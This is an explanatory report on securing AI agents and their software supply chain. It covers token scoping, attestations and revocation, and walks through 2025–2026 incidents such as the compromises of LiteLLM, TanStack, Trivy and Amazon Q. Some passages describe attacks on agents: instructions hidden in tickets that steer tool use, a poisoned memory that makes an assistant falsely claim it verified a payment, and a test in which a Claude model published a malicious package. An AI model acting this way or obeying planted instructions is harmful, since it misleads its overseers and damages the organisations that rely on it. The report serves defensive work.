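The build pipeline has to write artifacts, so the shop needs to control who can act as the pipeline. If the shop's code is on GitHub, each pipeline run can get a signed identity token that records the run's repository and branch. The cloud provider issues a token for the "releaser" role only after verifying GitHub's signature and checking that the repository and branch meet the conditions in the role's trust policy.

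The condition should require both the release repository and its main branch. If it required only the repository, any developer who could push a side branch could add a workflow there and use it to obtain the role without review. If it accepted every repository the shop owns, a workflow in a forgotten test project could also obtain the role.

Such a condition shifts trust to the main branch, so the shop should also require a second person to review every change to it. Even then, the provider can't tell whether malicious code has entered a genuine run by another route, as it did at TanStack through the shared cache.

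Requiring human approval between building and release provides another chance to stop a bad update. Microsoft suggests extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletions, exports and privilege changes, and a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially. Models are harder to approve than ordinary code because nobody can judge 140 gigabytes of weights by reading them. The approver has to rely on test results and the provenance attestation.

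The approval should also name the model's digest. If the approver only agrees to release whatever is in "current", someone can swap the files afterwards. Approvals should be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* reserves them for decisions that warrant them.

### Short-lived tokens and useful logs

AWS recommends giving an agent tokens that last 15 to 60 minutes, each with a session policy that narrows the agent's role to the current task. For example, a token for answering a question about a parcel needn't permit refunds. If a thief copies a 60-minute token at a random moment in its lifetime, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. That is long enough to overwrite a chat template, so short-lived tokens still need narrow permissions.

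Cloudflare's model also binds each token to a secret key held by the software that runs the agent, so a thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without that key. An attacker whose code runs inside that software may be able to use the key as well.

Build systems need similar protection. After the attack on Microsoft's agent framework, Eric Paulsen advised companies to delete build environments after each job and set their credentials to expire within an hour, Help Net Security reports. He also recommended blocking outbound connections except to approved addresses, to stop malicious code from sending out stolen data.

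To investigate a theft, a company needs to know which identity did what. Microsoft wants logs to record the agent's identity, the role it used, the extent of its access, the resource, the action, the time and any user the agent was acting for. A shared identifier should link the agent's tool call to its effects in other systems. Microsoft considers a log of only the model's replies useless for forensics because it omits the tool calls and the permissions behind them.

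TrendAI suggests alerts for unexpected identities accessing model storage and for unusual changes to container images. With such an alert, the invented shop could have discovered Tuesday's overwritten folder before Wednesday's new copy loaded it. The shop should keep the logs where neither the agent nor the pipeline can alter them.

### Why changing the passwords is not enough

After a break-in, companies usually rotate their stored secrets, replacing passwords and keys. This doesn't cancel tokens that the provider has already issued. A token is a signed statement with an expiry time, and a service can check the signature and expiry time without checking the password behind the token. A workload identity may have no stored password to replace, because the provider issues tokens to whatever code runs in the workload.

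Suppose malicious code in the support agent obtains a 60-minute token at 10:00 and sends it to an attacker. At 10:10 the shop replaces every stored password. The token still works until 11:00, and the malicious code can request another if it is still running.

An explicit denial works faster because AWS evaluates its policies on every request. The shop first has to stop the malicious code, which would otherwise obtain a newer token. It can then deny all actions to any token that the role received before 10:15, and the stolen token will stop working with AWS.

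The security company StepSecurity gave similar advice after the attack on Microsoft's framework. It told affected teams to rotate secrets and also review their cloud role assignments and the outside identities that those roles trust. Removing a bad release isn't enough if the attacker still has permission to publish. After PyPI quarantined the first tampered version, the attacker was still able to upload a second.

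Microsoft recommends that companies practise in advance how to disable an agent's identity, replace its credentials and undo its unwanted changes. They should also confirm that the shutdown invalidates existing tokens.

### Whose identity should the agent use?

An agent can act under an account shared with other agents, the identity of the person it is helping, or its own identity. The choice affects what it can reach and what investigators can learn from the logs.

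| Identity | What a thief could use | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any agent on the account may do | The shared account, but not which agent acted |
| The user's identity | Everything the user may do | The user, even when the agent acted alone |
| The agent's own identity, with signed details of the user | Only what both the agent and the user may do | Both the agent and the user |

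An account shared by several agents is the easiest option to set up, but its access is the hardest to revoke. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* notes that a leaked shared key exposes every agent that holds it until the company replaces each copy. An agent that uses its user's identity instead has all of that user's permissions for the whole session. An assistant that only needs to read a manager's calendar could then also approve invoices on the manager's behalf.

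AWS prefers to give the agent its own identity and pass signed details of the user with each request. When a customer asks the support agent about a parcel, the agent sends the customer's signed details to the order tool, which returns only that customer's orders. An attacker who took over the agent could still misuse the details of customers who were talking to it, but couldn't look up other customers' orders.

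This works only if the tool checks those details on every call. Microsoft warns against tools that assume an earlier program has already checked them. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, write that the protocol lets operators decide whether to require authentication, and that operators often neglect it.

Some agents run without a user because a schedule, an alarm or another agent starts them. Only their own permissions limit what they can reach, so those permissions should be especially narrow.

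### What NIST and OWASP recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out its guidance on agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a possible project. The paper proposes adapting existing identity standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Candidates include OAuth, which lets a program act with limited permissions on someone's behalf, and SPIFFE, a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities.

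The proposed project would cover how to tell agents from people, grant agents permissions, link their actions to the users they represent, record what they do and track where their inputs came from. At first it would cover only agents inside companies and leave out those from untrusted outside sources.

The paper leaves more questions open than it resolves, including how to revoke an agent's keys and how to prevent anyone from tampering with its logs. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, so for now companies have a list of relevant standards but no tested NIST design to copy.

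In December 2025 OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, released a list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, and the reviewers included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. The list reflects expert judgement and doesn't measure how often each type of attack occurs.

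Two of the ten risks correspond closely to access governance and code signing. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, explains both with examples in *Agentic Security*. In "identity and privilege abuse", an agent ends up with more authority than it should have. For example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request, and that agent deletes a private repository or makes it public. The recommended protection is a token that works for only one workflow, with permission checked continuously.

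The other risk is "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities", in which an agent trusts outside tools, prompts or models that can alter its behaviour. For this risk, Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests, pinned versions, an inventory of AI components and isolated environments for third-party tools.

The list also includes a risk to human approval. In one example, someone plants false information in an assistant's memory, and the assistant declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements. A finance employee trusts the assistant and approves the fraudulent payment. For the same reason, a person who approves a model release should read the test results directly instead of an agent's summary.

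### Granting access when the work is unpredictable

Least privilege depends on knowing what a program will need. With ordinary software, an engineer can read the code and list the files and services it uses, but Errico and colleagues argue that nobody can determine beforehand which tools an agent will call or in what order. They regard this unpredictability as a core feature, since a useful agent tries another approach when the first one fails, and it can't do that if its role is too narrow. In its concept paper, NIST raises the same problem and asks for suggestions.

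The usual solution is to grant access for each task. The agent normally keeps a minimal role. When a task requires more access, the agent receives a token that covers only that task and expires when the task ends. AWS offers a tool that drafts a narrow policy from an agent's past activity. Administrators can use the draft as a starting point, but past activity may omit rare, legitimate actions and include some that the agent should never have taken.

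The objection is much weaker for model updates than for everyday work. A company can easily predict that the support agent will never need to overwrite its own weights or sign a release, even though nobody can predict the sequence in which it will look up orders and issue refunds. The company can therefore deny those permissions permanently and leave the agent free to choose how it uses the rest.

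Per-task access has two weaknesses. Someone has to decide whether each request is justified, and if a program approves whatever the agent asks for, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can get any access they request. The permissions for a legitimate task may also be all an attacker needs. TrendAI describes attacks in which instructions hidden in a support ticket or document make an agent misuse its approved tools. Role-based permissions offer little protection against this because the agent is allowed to take each individual action.

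The hardest case is an agent that builds and deploys software, one of the possible use cases NIST lists. Such an agent needs to write artifacts and start pipelines. The company can let it prepare a release under one identity, but should require a person with a separate identity to approve the release's exact digest before anything goes live.

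## Incidents: malicious releases of agent software

In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of several packages that developers use to build and run AI agents. Most were real packages under their usual names, so a developer who requested the right package still received the attacker's code.

Whether a signature check could have stopped such a release depends largely on where the malicious code entered. An attacker who has stolen only an upload password must upload the package directly to the registry, so it will lack the attestation from the project's build pipeline. But if the attacker can get code into the source repository or the build, the pipeline will publish and attest to it as usual.

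### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's agent-framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents in Python. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, on PyPI. Microsoft said in a post on 25 November that both uploads were unauthorised. The project's code repository was still offline at that point, and Microsoft said it would reopen the repository only when confident that doing so was safe.

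It is unclear how the attacker gained permission to publish, and Help Net Security noted that none of the reports explained it. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) says researchers suspect that someone got into an account with permission to publish the package. *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites The Register, blames unauthorised access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but this is unconfirmed. A GitHub administrator might be able to run Microsoft's release pipeline as well as upload packages, whereas a stolen PyPI password would allow only uploads.

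Both versions searched the computer for passwords, tokens and credential files and sent what they found to the attacker. They also tried to request new tokens from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, though StepSecurity cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether these requests succeeded. The code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. Because both versions also installed the genuine core of the framework, agents built on it kept working and their operators had no obvious reason to look for a problem.

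The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes in total. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, which stopped people from installing it. The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes. Anyone who installed either version between 20:35 and roughly 21:20 UTC was exposed, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. This includes people who had asked for "1.26 or newer" and received the latest version automatically.

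TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour. That roughly covers the 31 minutes when version 1.26.1 was available, and adding the eight minutes for 1.26.2 brings the figure to nearly 190. Both numbers are probably too high, since the usual rate includes users who had pinned an older version. But even one download can do serious harm if a build pipeline makes it. The hypothetical shop installs the newest framework each time it builds its container image. A build at 20:50 would have run the malicious code with the pipeline's permissions and packed it into the image. PyPI quarantined the package a quarter of an hour later, but the image would have stayed in the shop's private registry, and every copy of the support agent started from it would have run the code again.

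Microsoft has not always attested its releases of the framework. PyPI's *Get Started with Microsoft Agent Framework for Python Developers* shows no provenance for a January 2026 pre-release, and PyPI records that the uploader did not use trusted publishing. Microsoft may have changed its process in the ten months before the attack. Help Net Security's account of the attack doesn't mention attestations on the malicious versions or on 1.26.0, the last clean version.

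Whether a signature check would have protected users therefore depends on whether 1.26.0 had attestations and what access the attacker had, both of which are unknown. If 1.26.0 had attestations and the attacker had only an upload password, the malicious versions would have lacked them, and users who required them would have been safe. If Microsoft was still publishing without attestations, users could not have identified the malicious versions by their absence. If the attacker controlled the GitHub organisation, the malicious versions might have had genuine attestations. Microsoft took the repository offline, which fits this last possibility, though a cautious company might do the same after any break-in.

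Pinning would have worked in all of these cases. For example, a company that had pinned the digest of 1.26.0 would have kept installing that version until somebody changed the pin.

In an earlier attack, in May 2026, someone used stolen publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of Microsoft's kit for Azure Durable Functions, a cloud service, within 35 minutes. Developers download this package more than 400,000 times a month. StepSecurity found no matching tags, releases or pipeline runs in Microsoft's repository. Without a run, the pipeline could not have produced a genuine attestation, so users who required one would have rejected all three versions. That requirement would have been practical only if Microsoft normally provided attestations, since otherwise it would have blocked genuine releases too.

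### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 model providers. Many companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests from all their agents to the right model. The gateway holds the company's keys for these providers, which makes it an attractive target.

On 24 March 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI's advisory linked the theft to the security scanner Trivy, according to a report reposted on longform.social. The malicious code collected credentials from developers' computers, build pipelines and cloud settings. It also took configuration files and command histories, according to Okta, which sells identity software.

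Reports differ on how long these versions were available. Okta gives a window from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours, while the security company Sonatype says roughly two hours. Sonatype also says LiteLLM usually gets three million downloads a day, or 125,000 an hour.

Slides from the Python Software Foundation on Speaker Deck report 119,000 downloads of the compromised versions before PyPI quarantined them. This fits Sonatype's window better than Okta's longer one. Two hours of normal traffic would be about 250,000 downloads, and the slides put the share of installs without a pinned version at about 40 to 50 percent. Only those installs would have picked up the new versions, which gives 100,000 to 125,000 downloads. The same method would give at least 260,000 for Okta's window, in line with Okta's own rough estimate of hundreds of thousands.

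The number of affected organisations must be much smaller than the number of downloads, because one busy build pipeline can download the same package many times a day. The attackers said they had stolen more than 300 gigabytes of data, but Okta notes that they offered no evidence.

LiteLLM's maintainers released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, according to Forkast, which warned that recovery was far from over. Installing the clean version doesn't revoke credentials that the malicious one already sent to an attacker.

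LiteLLM's packages had no attestations in October 2026. If they also had none in March, users could not have identified the malicious versions by checking for attestations. If the project had attested every release, users could have rejected an upload that bypassed its pipeline. Okta says that users who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected.

### LiteLLM in October

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, this time in a single version, 1.107.0. According to StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents*, somebody changed one line of the project's build settings inside the build environment, which added extra files to all seven compiled packages for different operating systems. The changed line wasn't in that version's official source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed the code would have found nothing wrong. StepSecurity's summary doesn't explain how the attacker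 reached the build environment.

The extra files stole passwords and cloud credentials, and one part copied the gateway's database of provider keys. Another part checked every hour for further instructions to download and run. When StepSecurity examined it, the attacker had left those instructions blank, so infected machines received no new program. The hourly check was more dangerous for agents than the theft of keys, because an attacker who can run any program on a gateway could read the conversations that pass through it or change a model's replies, including the tool calls that an agent then carries out. StepSecurity doesn't report that anyone did this.

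The attacker had registered an internet address for the operation eight days earlier and tested part of the malicious code in the days before the release. The build finished at 11:21 UTC, and PyPI had stopped offering the version by 13:00, so it was available for at most an hour and 40 minutes.

StepSecurity points out that LiteLLM's packages had no attestations, so no record tied the upload to a particular pipeline run. But attestations might well have failed to prevent the attack. If the altered build ran in LiteLLM's usual pipeline, that pipeline would have attested to the malicious packages, and they would have passed a check for the expected repository and workflow.

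Attestations would still have helped investigators, who could have used a genuine one to find the exact run in which the change occurred. A missing attestation would have suggested that the attacker had built the packages somewhere else.

An independent rebuild would have helped LiteLLM's users more. Building version 1.107.0 from the source on GitHub would have produced packages without the extra files, and comparing them with the published packages would have revealed the additions. Even a list of the files added since the previous version would have given a reviewer something to question.

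### TanStack and true attestations

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. TanStack's JavaScript libraries are general tools for building web applications and aren't specific to AI, but the attack is important here because the malicious packages had valid attestations. Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and reports that developers download the affected packages millions of times a week.

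The attackers published the packages through TanStack's hijacked pipeline. The packages contained a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm stole secrets from the build pipelines of people who installed the packages and used those secrets to infect more packages. StepSecurity detected the attack and notified the maintainers the same day.

A company that verified one of these packages would still have installed the worm, because every statement in the attestation was true. The attestation records only which pipeline produced the file, not whether TanStack's maintainers intended to release the code. Maintainers normally control what their pipeline builds, so its output is usually what they intended to release, but an attacker who controls the pipeline's input can make it build something else. One specialist told SC Media that such attackers "act as the trusted build system itself",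 and that this bypasses many of the defences companies rely on.

Kurmi describes the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3, but SLSA's maintainers rate the platform at Level 2, and the poisoned cache supports their rating. A company that assumed Level 3 would have trusted these packages more than the platform's isolation justified.

TanStack was one target in a longer campaign that had already reached AI software. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that TeamPCP had been active since at least March 2026, starting with LiteLLM and spreading to more than a dozen targets. Earlier in the year, attackers had also compromised the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden through its build pipeline. Another malicious release was version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, a Python framework that checks language models' inputs and outputs. PyPI quarantined it within about two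 hours, according to Vulners' *PT-2026-41973*.

### Malicious code in the source repository

Rebuilding the TanStack packages from source would probably have exposed the malicious code, since it came from the cache. A rebuild would not have helped with a similar attack in October 2026 on Tensorlake, which makes infrastructure for AI agents.

At 01:20 UTC on 7 October, an attacker added malicious files directly to the main branch of Tensorlake's public repository under a maintainer's name, then made seven more changes over the next few hours. Nobody reviewed these changes. Almost 24 hours later, the repository's own release workflow published version 0.5.144 of the tensorlake package on npm with a valid attestation. The package was still available when StepSecurity published its account of the attack.

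StepSecurity compared the package with the main branch and found that the files matched. An independent rebuild would therefore have produced the same malicious package and confirmed that the official one was correct. A rule about the source, such as requiring a second person to approve every change before publication, might have stopped this release. Users could enforce a similar rule if the project published source attestations recording such reviews.

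The malicious code avoided build systems and attacked developers' own computers. It stole tokens, cloud keys and the configuration files of AI coding tools. When it obtained a GitHub token, it also added configuration files to the victim's repositories that would run the malware again when someone opened the project in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or in the editor VS Code.

The malware also checked the stolen GitHub token every minute for up to a day and deleted the victim's home folder if GitHub rejected it. Revoking the token, the usual response to a theft, could therefore trigger the deletion, so StepSecurity advised victims to remove the checking program before they revoked any tokens.

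Some attacks leave the main branch untouched. In October 2026 an attacker targeted SubQuery, a non-AI data framework, by creating a temporary branch and replacing the project's release workflow there. The new workflow first published a harmless test version to check that the method worked. About half an hour later, the attacker had the workflow replace the genuine package with a malicious one after the build. The attacker deleted the branch about two minutes before the malicious package appeared on npm. A publishing rule that accepted only the main branch would have blocked this method, but it would not have protected Tensorlake, where the attacker could already write to that branch.

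### Skills and plugins that turn malicious later

In August 2026, a campaign on the skill registry skills.sh used skills that were harmless at first and turned malicious in later updates. Someone who reads a skill before installing it has reviewed only that version, and an agent that later fetches the skill by name may receive different instructions and scripts.

A signature wouldn't have helped if the same person published both the harmless and the malicious version. That person would have signed both, and every identity check would have passed. An attacker who creates a skill also doesn't need to steal credentials, because the registry lets publishers update their own work.

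A pinned digest does protect against this. The invented shop's pipeline installs the parcel-tracking skill by name at each image build, so it would have picked up a malicious update. With a pin, it would have kept the version the shop's developers had reviewed. The protection lasts only as long as someone reviews each new version before changing the pin, reading the skill's written instructions as carefully as its code.

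Plugins for agents carry the same risk. In September 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of an npm plugin by MemTensor that gives long-term memory to OpenClaw, a program for running agents. StepSecurity found that the altered plugin launched a hidden program whenever OpenClaw started or the agent searched its memory, and that it passed along the user's prompt with each search. The malicious code did not run during installation, so a scanner that examined only installation scripts would have missed it. But the package had grown from about 272 kilobytes to 43.6 megabytes, and a pipeline could easily pause for human review when a package's size changes that much.

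### PyPI's warnings about missing attestations

Attestations help in these cases only if companies notice when one is missing or has changed. PyPI now makes this easier. In July 2026 it announced a Security tab for each project's page, with indicators for missing or changed provenance (PyPI, 2026). The warnings followed in November.

Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* explains how they work. A release has full provenance if every file in it has at least one attestation. PyPI warns users in these situations:

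- Only some of a release's files have attestations.
- Files in the same release come from different repositories or build systems.
- The release comes from a different repository or workflow than a previous version.
- A project that used to provide attestations has stopped.

The last warning is aimed at attacks like the one on the Azure Durable Functions kit. If a project has attested all its previous releases and an attacker uploads a new one with a stolen password, the new release lacks an attestation and PyPI displays a warning. To avoid the warning, the attacker would also have to gain control of the project's pipeline.

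The warnings depend on a project's history, so they don't help with projects that have never used attestations. For LiteLLM in October, PyPI would have had no earlier attestation to compare with. A release without provenance isn't necessarily malicious. Nicole Harris, who works on PyPI's design, told Help Net Security that missing provenance is common for older releases and projects that haven't set up trusted publishing. A warning about a changed workflow can also have an innocent cause, such as a company renaming itself or moving its repository.

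*Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was new and had no history, but 15 real systems ran it within an hour.

Most automated builds also never open PyPI's website, so a pipeline needs to make the same comparison itself. Python's newer standard lock file format, pylock.toml, can store each package's attestation details alongside its digest. A program can compare these details with PyPI's current records, or a reviewer can look for them when someone proposes an update. Python developer Brett Cannon's snarky.ca post *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* advises reviewers that if the details suddenly disappear, something bad has probably happened. That is a little strong, given the innocent causes that PyPI describes, but a disappearance is a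 good reason to delay an update until the maintainers explain it.

In July 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for releases published more than 14 days earlier. Before then, someone with upload access could have added a malicious file to an old version that users already trusted.

### Waiting before installing

Security companies and PyPI caught several of these releases quickly. Agent-framework's malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, LiteLLM's October version for less than two hours, and its March versions for somewhere between 2 and 5.5 hours. A company that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided all of these versions, even without checking signatures.

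StepSecurity sells a tool that enforces such a delay, so it has an interest in recommending one, but the timing of these attacks supports the idea. The delay can work without other customers becoming victims first, because security companies scan new packages as they appear. Its main drawback is that urgent security fixes also arrive late, unless someone approves an exception. The delay also fails if nobody detects the attack during the waiting period, which is more likely for an obscure skill than for a package with millions of downloads.

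### Which releases verification would have stopped

The table assumes that a company requires an attestation from the expected pipeline whenever a project normally provides one. For other projects, the company's check only shows a warning, because requiring an attestation would also block their genuine releases. "Blocked" means the check would have rejected the malicious release, "flagged" means it would have shown the same warning as for a genuine release, and "passed" means it would have found nothing wrong.

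| Release | Where the malicious code entered | Result with the project's actual practice | Result if the project had attested every release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Durable Functions kit, May 2026 | Direct upload with stolen credentials | Blocked if Microsoft normally attested it, otherwise flagged | Blocked |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Release with stolen credentials | Flagged, if the project had no attestations in March either | Blocked, unless the attackers could also run the pipeline |
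| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 2026 | Unknown | Flagged, if Microsoft still published without attestations | Blocked if the attacker had only an upload password, passed if they controlled the pipeline |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Build environment | Flagged | Passed, if the usual pipeline built it |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Shared cache in the pipeline | Passed | Passed |
| Tensorlake 0.5.144, October 2026 | Main branch of the source repository | Passed | Passed |
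| Skills on skills.sh, August 2026 | Later updates to harmless skills | Flagged, if the skills had no attestations | Passed, if the usual publisher released the update |

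## Incidents: stolen credentials and excessive cloud permissions

Several of the malicious releases of 2026 began with a stolen credential. What a thief can reach depends on the credential's permissions, which are often far broader than the company realises. In attacks during 2025 and 2026, people who started with a single token gained control of a company's AWS environment, a security scanner that other companies run in their pipelines, and the source code of a released coding agent.

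### From a plugin update to an AWS administrator

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Google doesn't name the victim and calls the attacker UNC6426. The attacker started with one developer's GitHub token and gained full administrator rights in the victim's AWS environment in less than 72 hours.

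The attack started outside the company, with Nx, a popular JavaScript framework. According to The Hacker News (2026), Nx had a GitHub workflow that gave outside contributors' code elevated privileges, much like the one attackers later exploited at TanStack. In August 2025 someone used the Nx workflow to obtain a token and publish malicious versions of Nx on npm, which contained a credential-stealing program called QUIETVAULT.

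An employee of the victim company then opened a code editor that had an Nx plugin. The plugin updated itself, and the update ran QUIETVAULT. To find files worth stealing, the program prompted a language-model tool already installed on the computer for a list of configuration files. QUIETVAULT took the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository. Later that day, someone used the token to make the first unauthorised requests to the company's GitHub.

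Two days after the theft, UNC6426 began exploring the company's repositories with Nord Stream, an open-source tool that adds malicious pipelines to a project to extract its secrets. This gave the attacker the credentials of a GitHub service account. The next day the attacker used that account to request access to AWS. The company had configured AWS to trust its GitHub pipelines, so AWS issued temporary tokens for a build role called "Github-Actions-CloudFormation".

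CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates servers, databases and roles from a template. The build role had permission to create new roles, so UNC6426 submitted a template that only created a role with full administrator rights. With that role, the attacker copied files from the company's storage, deleted production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. The attacker also renamed all the company's internal repositories and made them public. The company detected the attack three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the attacker's access.

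A narrower permission could have stopped or limited the attacker at almost every step:

| Step | What the attacker relied on | What would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious update runs on a developer's computer | Packages can run scripts when they install | A package manager that blocks these scripts, or a sandbox |
| The stolen token opens the company's GitHub | A token with broad access | A token for specific repositories, with a short expiry |
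| A malicious pipeline extracts a service account's credentials | Permission to add or change pipelines | A token without that permission |
| The service account obtains AWS tokens | AWS's trust in the company's GitHub pipelines | A trust policy that accepts only a protected branch of the release repository |
| The build role creates an administrator | Permanent permission to create roles and attach policies | No such permission, or separate approval for each use |
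| The administrator copies and deletes data | Access to production from outside the company | Limits on which networks and identities can reach production |

Google recommends most of these measures. Those for the malicious pipeline and the AWS tokens are inferences, because Google doesn't describe the GitHub token's exact rights or the conditions in the role's trust policy.

The permission to create roles was the most damaging. Google judges that without it, the attacker's path would have been "significantly delayed or blocked entirely". The attacker could still have used the build role to damage whatever it normally deployed, but not to gain administrator access. Google also suggests letting such a role update existing CloudFormation templates but not deploy new ones. This is weaker protection on its own, because an update to an existing template can also add a new role.

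Short-lived tokens made little difference here. The company's pipelines stored no AWS password, and the tokens that UNC6426 obtained would have expired. But the attacker needed only enough time to submit one template, which created a role with no expiry date.

Google doesn't report that the victim ran AI agents, but an attacker with the same permissions at the invented shop could overwrite the support agent's weights, replace its container image and rewrite the policies that protect both.

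The same report describes another attacker, UNC4899, who stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency. The attacker reconfigured the victim's build system to print its access tokens into the logs, and found one for a highly privileged account. The attacker used this token to install a backdoor, to keep access after the token expired. Later, the attacker found database passwords in a container's settings, used them to reset the passwords and login protection of several valuable customer accounts, and withdrew the money.

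### The Trivy scanner

Trivy is an open-source security scanner that companies run in their build pipelines. A scanner needs little access of its own, but it often runs beside build steps that hold cloud keys and publishing tokens. Anyone who can alter the scanner may be able to steal those credentials.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the GitHub workflows of Trivy, which Aqua Security maintains, and extracted a privileged access token, according to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced the project's credentials, but some of the old ones remained valid. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record, adds that the team did not revoke the old credentials all at once. The attacker may have used an old token to read the new secrets during the few days the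 replacement took. Aqua confirms only that the attacker kept some access.

On 19 March the attacker used that access. Many companies run Trivy through trivy-action, a GitHub Action (a ready-made pipeline step) that they refer to by a version tag. A tag can be changed to point to different code. At about 17:43 UTC the attacker changed 76 of the 77 trivy-action tags, and all seven tags for a related action called setup-trivy, to point to malicious code. The attacker also used one of the project's service accounts to start its release automation, which published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

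Other companies' pipelines then ran the attacker's code, although their configuration had not changed. On machines hosted by GitHub, the code read the pipeline's secrets from memory. On companies' own machines, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud keys, Kubernetes tokens and other credentials. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled Aqua's. The genuine scan ran afterwards, so the results looked normal.

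The attacker disguised each malicious commit by copying the author, dates and message of the original. However, GitHub had signed the original commits, and the forgeries had no signature. Some forgeries were also dated 2021 even though they followed a commit from March 2026. Investigators could use these clues, but a pipeline that fetches an action by its tag doesn't normally check for a commit signature. Pipelines that had pinned the action to a commit were safe from the repointed tags.

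Aqua gives two reasons why one tag, 0.35.0, was not repointed. In one passage, it credits a GitHub setting that makes releases immutable. In another, it says the tag already pointed to the code that the attacker was using as a base, and that changing it risked drawing attention to the latest release. If the setting protected that tag, it might also have protected the other 76. Aqua also found that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the repointed tags. The attacker may have locked them after changing them, which would only have made the malicious code harder to remove.

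The Trivy team says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, within three hours. But Aqua's own exposure times indicate that trivy-action remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attacker moved the tags. On 22 March the attacker got back in, published two more malicious container images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

Aqua reports no sign that the attack affected its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems that share no secrets with the open-source project. It also adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review, so the malicious version never entered the commercial build.

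### What one Trivy user lost

The Trivy attack hit the European Commission as well as LiteLLM. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concludes with high confidence in *European Commission cloud breach* (2026) that the attacker got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a compromised version through its normal updates.

On 19 March, the day the tags moved, the attacker obtained an AWS key with management rights over other Commission accounts. The attacker used it the same day to search for more secrets and created another key for an existing user, which was less conspicuous than adding a new user. Cancelling only the stolen key would have left the new one working.

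The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft, and secured the stolen key the next day. By then the attacker had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the systems behind the "europa.eu" websites. The data contained names, email addresses and some email content, and related to as many as 71 clients of the hosting service, including at least 29 EU bodies outside the Commission. A criminal group called ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March.

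The attacker could have used the key's management rights to move into other accounts, but CERT-EU had found no sign of this. The attacker also hadn't altered any websites. Someone who held a similar key for an AI company's account might be more interested in changing files than copying them, and five days would be plenty of time to replace a model.

CERT-EU recommends limiting the cloud credentials in build pipelines to the permissions they need, and restricting sensitive actions across all of an organisation's accounts. A company could also run the scanner in a separate job without cloud credentials, so that a malicious scanner would find little to steal, though it could still steal any source code the job could read.

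### The Amazon Q Developer extension

In July 2025 an outsider added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant extension for the VS Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the extension's build configuration.

The token came from AWS CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building software. AWS (2025) explains in a second bulletin that a project can set CodeBuild to build every pull request, which is a proposed change to the source code. Anyone can submit one to a public project, so an attacker can submit code that searches the build machine's memory and finds the token that CodeBuild uses to access the repository. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences demonstrated the technique to AWS, which then discovered that an attacker had already used it.

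The token gave the attacker write access to the repository as well as read access. The attacker used it to commit malicious code, which Amazon's release process automatically included in version 1.84.0. A read-only token would have revealed little, because the extension's source code was public.

The injected code would have called the Q Developer command-line agent on the user's computer, according to the vulnerability record reproduced in Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. The code never ran because it contained a syntax error. AWS withdrew the affected version, replaced the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

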